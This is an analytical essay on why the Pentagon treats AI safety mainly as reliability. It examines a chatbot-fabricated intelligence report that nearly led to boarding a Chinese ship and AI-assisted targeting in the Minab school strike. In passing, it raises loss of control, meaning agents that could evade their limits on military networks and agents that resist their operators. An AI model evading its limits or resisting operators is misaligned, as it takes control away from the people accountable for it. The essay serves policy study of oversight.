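Large organisations tend to handle new problems with procedures they built for old ones, as Graham Allison argued in *Essence of Decision* (1971), his study of the Cuban missile crisis. The Pentagon has spent decades testing whether a missile works in heavy rain or a radar can tell an airliner from a bomber, so its testers naturally ask whether a new AI tool does its job. They have no equally familiar procedure for checking whether a model is hiding its intentions.

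If this habit shapes the department's approach, the focus on reliability should survive a change of president, and it has. The frontier risks that resemble problems the military already knows should also get the most attention. The NSA, for example, measures models' ability to hack, which is work the agency does itself. The British and Chinese militaries also concentrate on reliability, even though their governments are very different, which suggests that the habit comes more from military work than from American politics.

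The habit is harder to reconcile with the department's neglect of reliability. Only three of the ten posts in its Responsible AI Division are filled, and an organisation that cared whether its AI works would presumably fill more. The habit seems to determine what the Pentagon means by safety, but not how much it will spend on it.

It also suits the newest tools poorly. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, point out that older military AI did one task and stayed fixed, whereas generative models do many tasks and change constantly. They cite the HalluLens benchmark, on which frontier models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. The benchmark dates from 2025 and was designed to provoke such errors, so these rates probably overstate how often current models err in ordinary use. The wide range matters more here, because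 a model that passes a test on one task may do badly on the next.

Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) helps to explain why the department has adapted unevenly. He argued that armed forces adopt an innovation more slowly the more it costs and the more reorganisation it requires. A chatbot licence costs little per person and requires almost no reorganisation. More than 1.3 million personnel used GenAI.mil in its first five months, according to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*.

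Redesigning how a headquarters plans a campaign is far more disruptive than giving staff access to models. Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed its own July deadline for first demonstrations of the pace-setting projects and had not commented on their status by mid-August. New testing methods also require reorganisation, so Horowitz's theory would predict that access to models spreads faster than the ability to check them, even if no one opposes checking.

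### Dependence on commercial suppliers

Because the Pentagon cannot build a frontier model, it learns about many risks from the companies that can. It might also avoid demands that would drive a supplier away. If this dependence shapes its approach, the Pentagon would probably know roughly what its suppliers tell it about risks, and would probably give way when an important supplier insists on a limit.

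The evidence supports the first half of that prediction. The department asks AI companies for forecasts of risk and hired one to design its tests of language models. But when Anthropic was the only frontier developer on its most highly classified networks, the department approved more suppliers rather than give way to it. By Kane and Chaudhry's count, the number of suppliers rose from one to eight on 1 May, with no matching increase in staff or equipment for evaluating their models.

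With more suppliers, no single company can hold up an operation. But if all eight suppliers play down the same fault, the department still needs its own people to find it. Dependence on suppliers therefore explains the Pentagon's knowledge of frontier AI better than its decisions.

### The views of political leaders

Scholars disagree about how much political leaders can change a military. Barry Posen studied Britain, France and Germany between the world wars in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) and found that armed forces seldom reform themselves, and that civilians push them to reform when a foreign threat grows. Stephen Peter Rosen argued in *Winning the Next War* (1991) that lasting change comes from senior officers who create careers for younger officers in a new way of fighting.

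Posen's account implies that the Pentagon's approach to AI could change within months of a new Secretary taking office, while Rosen's implies that it would change over a generation, as officers who know how to test AI agents rise to command. The record since 2025 partly supports both. The things a Secretary controls directly changed fast. Hegseth cut the testing office, created a board to waive requirements and promised that the military was using "every tool of AI" against Iran, as quoted in The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. But the ethical principles and the focus on reliability survived.

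Leadership does not explain everything that went wrong. The Responsible AI Working Council stopped meeting while Biden was president, and the Pathway was already behind schedule. The same leaders also do not always take a consistent view. Trump's memorandum of June 2026 was more cautious than Hegseth's strategy of January.

The value of that caution depends on who carries it out. The memorandum made assurance, which means ensuring that AI is reliable, controllable and lawful, one of its four pillars. But Kane and Chaudhry found that it named no office to do the work and directed no money to it. They think many of the barriers that Hegseth removed should have gone long ago, but they object that the department removed an old system of checks without building a new one.

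### Frontier risk as another agency's job

The Pentagon may pay little attention to loss of control because presidents have given most of that work to other parts of government, rather than because it dismisses the danger. CAISI tests models for the Commerce Department, the Department of Energy knows the most about nuclear weapons design, and the Director of National Intelligence heads the Super Intelligence Force.

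If that were the main reason, we would expect the department to act promptly once given a duty of its own. The NSA set up its benchmarking after Trump's order, and the White House announced two months later that the testing framework was complete. Britain's arrangements also show that a defence ministry can reasonably leave frontier testing to civilians.

The steering committee on AGI is evidence against this explanation. Congress assigned that task specifically to the Pentagon, and there is still no public sign that the committee has met. The civilian agencies may also not be equipped to do all the work, given CAISI's small budget. However the work is divided, the department is still responsible for the agents on its own networks, which could evade their limits there just as they could in a company's data centre.

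### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the case on CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

The error began when an analyst in a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The intelligence came from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

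Commanders treated the report like any other. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely and discovered that AI had helped produce the report and that the chatbot had misidentified the material. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that CNN relied on four anonymous sources. The operation stopped before anyone boarded, and the ship continued on its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

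The cargo remains unknown, but a manifest listing vacuum pumps, for example, could lead to this kind of mistake. Food factories use vacuum pumps for packaging, and enrichment plants use them for uranium. A careful analyst would ask who had ordered the pumps and whether they were the type used for enrichment, while a chatbot might connect them with an unrelated intercepted conversation and state its conclusion with complete confidence.

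The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. Officers are used to trusting a document in the standard format because they assume an analyst has weighed the evidence behind it. Here the format hid the fact that the central claim came from a chatbot. TechRadar notes that it is unclear whether anyone checked the claim before the report went out, or whether the analyst knew the chatbot had added its own conclusion.

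The analyst's error may reflect wider problems rather than unusual carelessness. One of CNN's sources said such errors had happened before, according to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian account. Some older intelligence officials, including supporters of military AI, said the technology had put analysts under pressure to produce reports faster. Several sources thought younger analysts trusted the tools too readily. Different parts of the government also use different tools, with no common standard for checking the output. One source said AI lets people reach bad ideas faster, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*.

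Some of the coverage goes beyond the evidence. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* points out that too little is public to know whether a boarding would have led to fighting, although one source said the report "almost started a war". The ship's name, the exact date and the chatbot are also unknown. The chatbot could have been a commercial product or a government one, though a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones.

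The department does not appear to have given its own account of the case. The Western Journal credits the story to the Department of War but quotes no statement, and neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to CNN. The public account therefore relies on anonymous sources, although four of them described the case.

The department has not announced any change of procedure since, though it may have made one privately. Its newest public rules would not have caught the error. One instruction requires developers to treat AI output as unverified, but it covers only software. A similar rule for intelligence would have required the analyst to check the manifest before sending anything. The October practices on control incidents would not apply either, because the chatbot answered a question and stayed within its limits.

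This was a failure of reliability. CNN contrasted the case with fears of AI "going out of control", according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. But the error could have led to a confrontation between two nuclear powers, so an unreliable tool under full human command can also create a risk of catastrophe.

### Operation Epic Fury and the school in Minab

The war with Iran was also the first large test of frontier AI in American targeting. In the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, which began on 28 February 2026, Central Command used Claude through the Maven Smart System to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets. Drawing on press reports, Kane and Chaudhry write that this was more than double the pace of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes over 38 days, according to Pentagon data they cite.

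A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If twenty teams shared the work around the clock, each would have about 29 minutes per target. That might be enough for a missile launcher in open desert but far too little for a building whose use had changed. The daily total measures how fast the list grew, but not how long people spent checking each target before a strike.

On the first day of the campaign, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in Minab. It killed 157 people, including about 123 children, according to United Nations investigators cited by The Western Journal. The dispute is about how much AI contributed:

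| Claim about Minab | Support |
|---|---|
| The strike killed 157 people at the school | United Nations investigators |
| Planners used AI in the wider targeting process | Press reports |
| Old intelligence, poor imagery and too much reliance on Maven contributed | Officials' account to Bloomberg of an internal review |
| AI itself took the school for a military base | A rival supplier's opinion |
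| Claude selected the school | No public finding |

The officials' account is the most important evidence, because the Pentagon had no obvious reason to blame its own main targeting software. But "reliance on Maven" could mean several things, because Maven brings many sources together on one screen. If an old database listed the building as part of a base, an officer using paper files might have made the same mistake. If the software ranked the building as a target and nobody looked for a recent photograph, AI played a larger part in the mistake.

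Tyler Saltsman, whose company EdgeRunner AI sells smaller models for military use, said flatly that the "AI was wrong" and still identified the school as a base. He would gain if the Pentagon stopped buying general-purpose models, and the published findings don't settle whether he is right. Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project was more careful, comparing Minab with the 1999 American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which resulted from bad map information and did not involve AI.

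Lynch's comparison is a fair warning against blaming AI for every targeting error, but it doesn't rule out AI as a contributing cause, because a faster process leaves less time to notice that a record is out of date. Investigators could help clarify AI's role by publishing when someone last examined an image of the building, how long the final check took, and whether Maven displayed the age of its data.

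At a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September, witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, because AI shortens the time in which a person could intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Critics added that the concern goes beyond weapons that choose their own targets.

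The wider concern exposes a gap in the Pentagon's rules, because Directive 3000.09 governs autonomy in the weapon. If Maven proposes a building as a target and an officer approves it after a few seconds, a crew can fire an ordinary missile at it without any special review. The officer has formally made the decision but may have used very little judgement. According to Hindustan Times, one of CNN's sources similarly complained that no real guidance explains how a human in the loop will prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly troops. Neither the testimony nor the source's complaint shows that approval failed in this way at Minab.

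### Do accidents change minds?

Past experience gives little reason to expect the Pentagon to learn quickly. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan studied accidents and close calls with American nuclear weapons. He found that the organisations involved often learned little, partly because people had reasons to hide mistakes and partly because leaders treated close calls as proof that the safeguards worked.

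A commander could easily interpret the ship case that way, concluding that the system had worked because officials caught the error before anyone boarded. He could also conclude that the system had failed at every step until the last. One of CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before, which supports the second conclusion, since officials in a healthy system would have learned from them.

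The Pentagon investigated the Minab strike, as one would expect of an organisation that takes reliability seriously. In April, less than two months after the strike, it approved a targeting doctrine in which it warned against relying too heavily on AI but also anticipated fully autonomous systems. It is not known whether Minab influenced either passage. In September, five days after CNN's story, Stanley rejected a proposal to slow frontier AI development and praised the growth of GenAI.mil, but this doesn't show that he considered existing checks on intelligence reports adequate.

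The attack on Hugging Face has had a clearer public effect. Within three months, the NSA had helped write the practices on control incidents. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack within days, and independent investigators published their findings. The public learned of the ship case months later through leaks, and of the internal review of Minab from officials who talked to a reporter. An accident's effect may therefore depend as much on publicity as on the harm it causes. Three cases are too few to be sure, especially since the NSA's practices were voluntary and required little of the department.

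### Which explanations the evidence favours

The best-supported explanation is the Pentagon's habit of treating safety as reliability. It explains why the approach carried over between two administrations, why it resembles that of foreign militaries, and why the NSA concentrates on hacking. Leadership best explains what changed after January 2025, especially the cuts to testing and the willingness to waive rules. The evidence that dependence on suppliers shapes the department's decisions is weaker, because the Pentagon broke with the supplier it had relied on most.

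The influence of rivalry with China is difficult to separate from that of the Pentagon's leadership. Hegseth may be removing checks because he fears China, or because he dislikes them and finds China a persuasive justification. His public statements would look the same in both cases. A long pause in Chinese progress would help distinguish the two, since a Secretary who was mainly worried about China could then allow more testing.

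The reliability habit and the division of labour are also hard to tell apart, because either would lead the Pentagon to leave loss of control to civilians. The habit may even have produced the division, if presidents gave the NSA only hacking because that was what it knew. The AGI steering committee's report, due to Congress by 31 January 2027, should help distinguish them, because this time the task belongs to the Pentagon. If the report deals seriously with agents that resist their operators, the department may have left the problem alone only because no one had assigned it. If the report reduces the question to whether each tool performs its mission, the habit is probably the stronger influence.
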